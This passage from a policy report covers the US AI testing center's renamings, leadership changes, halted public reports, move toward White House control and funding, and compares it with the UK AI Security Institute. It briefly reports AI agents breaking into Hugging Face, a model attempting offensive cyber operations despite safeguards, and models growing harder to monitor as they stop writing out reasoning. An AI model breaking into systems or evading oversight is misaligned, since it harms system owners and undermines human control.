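The statement uses the word "safety" only in the old name, but the center's work with companies hardly changed. It could still test models before release if the developer agreed, and biology and cybersecurity remained among its main subjects. The taskforce continued to expand, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

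The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks may have been meant to exclude more speculative ones, such as a future model acting outside human control. If so, the distinction lasted only a year, until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and made loss of control much easier to demonstrate.

The international task changed the most. The center still belonged to the network that was trying to make governments' tests compatible, but now it was also supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules. These jobs can conflict, because if the center helped another government develop a good test, that government might later require companies to pass it.

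Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a new name for the same core mission and a sign of bipartisan support. The center's record over the following year mostly fits MacKenzie's view, since it kept testing models and reached agreements with more companies. But Carvao's concern about accountability looks stronger given later events.

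### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process at the time and that a department official thanked him for being willing to serve. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis Transformer published that summer, describes Burns as four days into the job when the White House intervened, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

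The department instead appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

### The halt in published reports

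The change in publishing followed an executive order on AI and security that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order proposed that companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the center's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

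The Journal also reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. They were worried that people would use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could continue its tests and share the results within government. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and gave no explanation.

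Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center resume publishing as much as possible, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the National Security Agency's role but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

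In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the center had stopped publishing the part of its evaluations that covers whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda (Khanna, 2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration itself had told the center to study this and to publish its findings "as appropriate".

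The halt was partial. In July, NIST published a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The center has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model found a weakness in widely used software could help an attacker find it too. That doesn't justify withholding a model's overall score, or the fact that its safeguards failed, which the center could publish without explaining how to repeat the attack. A security reason for withholding results about propaganda is even harder to see.

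Without published reports, outsiders also cannot check the center's work as they could with the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Closer to the White House

The center was renamed again because President Trump disliked the word "artificial". He had complained about it since July 2025, according to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), and chose "Super Intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026. A week later he ordered the executive branch to use the new term. By 12 October, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary, and there is little sign that it altered the center's mission.

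A change in management mattered more. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

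Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House would politicize decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that the center would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. The critics' fears are reasonable because Cairncross was among the officials who had reportedly stopped the center's public reports. An employee who finds problems with a popular American model might now have to report them first to people with a strong political interest in the company's success.

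Others thought the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. It had little influence where it was. In mid-2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Direct access to those people could give the center's evidence more weight.

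The center was also hard to call independent before the move. The White House had removed one director and halted the center's reports while it was formally part of NIST. Moving its leaders closer may make such interference easier, but leaving them where they were would not have prevented it. A law could protect the center better, particularly if it required the center to publish its findings and gave its director a fixed term.

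### Money and a new bill

The center still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counted half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. By Transformer's count, the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The difference showed in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

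In June 2026, the House science committee tried again to give the center a basis in law, approving the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would support a larger sum. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the center would still depend on a separate budget decision each year.

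Some lawmakers wanted to go further. A draft of a broader AI bill would have authorised $100 million, and the committee's bill calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Supporters of moving it argue that the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which may conflict with thorough testing. Some have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience. More money would help the center test more models, but companies would still be free to ignore its advice.

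### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

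Critics worried that this would leave out harms that people already experience. A recruitment system that unfairly rejects women does not threaten national security, but it can deny many of them jobs. The Bletchley Declaration had listed bias among the problems governments should address. In the government's defence, a small organisation may do better work on a few severe risks than on every possible harm, and discrimination is already illegal in Britain. But the regulators who enforce that law do not have the institute's early access to models.

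In July 2026, the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It already had close links to the centre of government. Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Neither the institute nor the American center has regulatory powers, but Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government.

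The UK institute is therefore at least as close to political power as its American counterpart, but it still publishes research that could embarrass the companies it depends on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it released in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which can help people understand what a model is doing. It concludes that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace that written reasoning. The institute has dropped "safety" from its name but still studies human control of advanced models, one of the main concerns at Bletchley.
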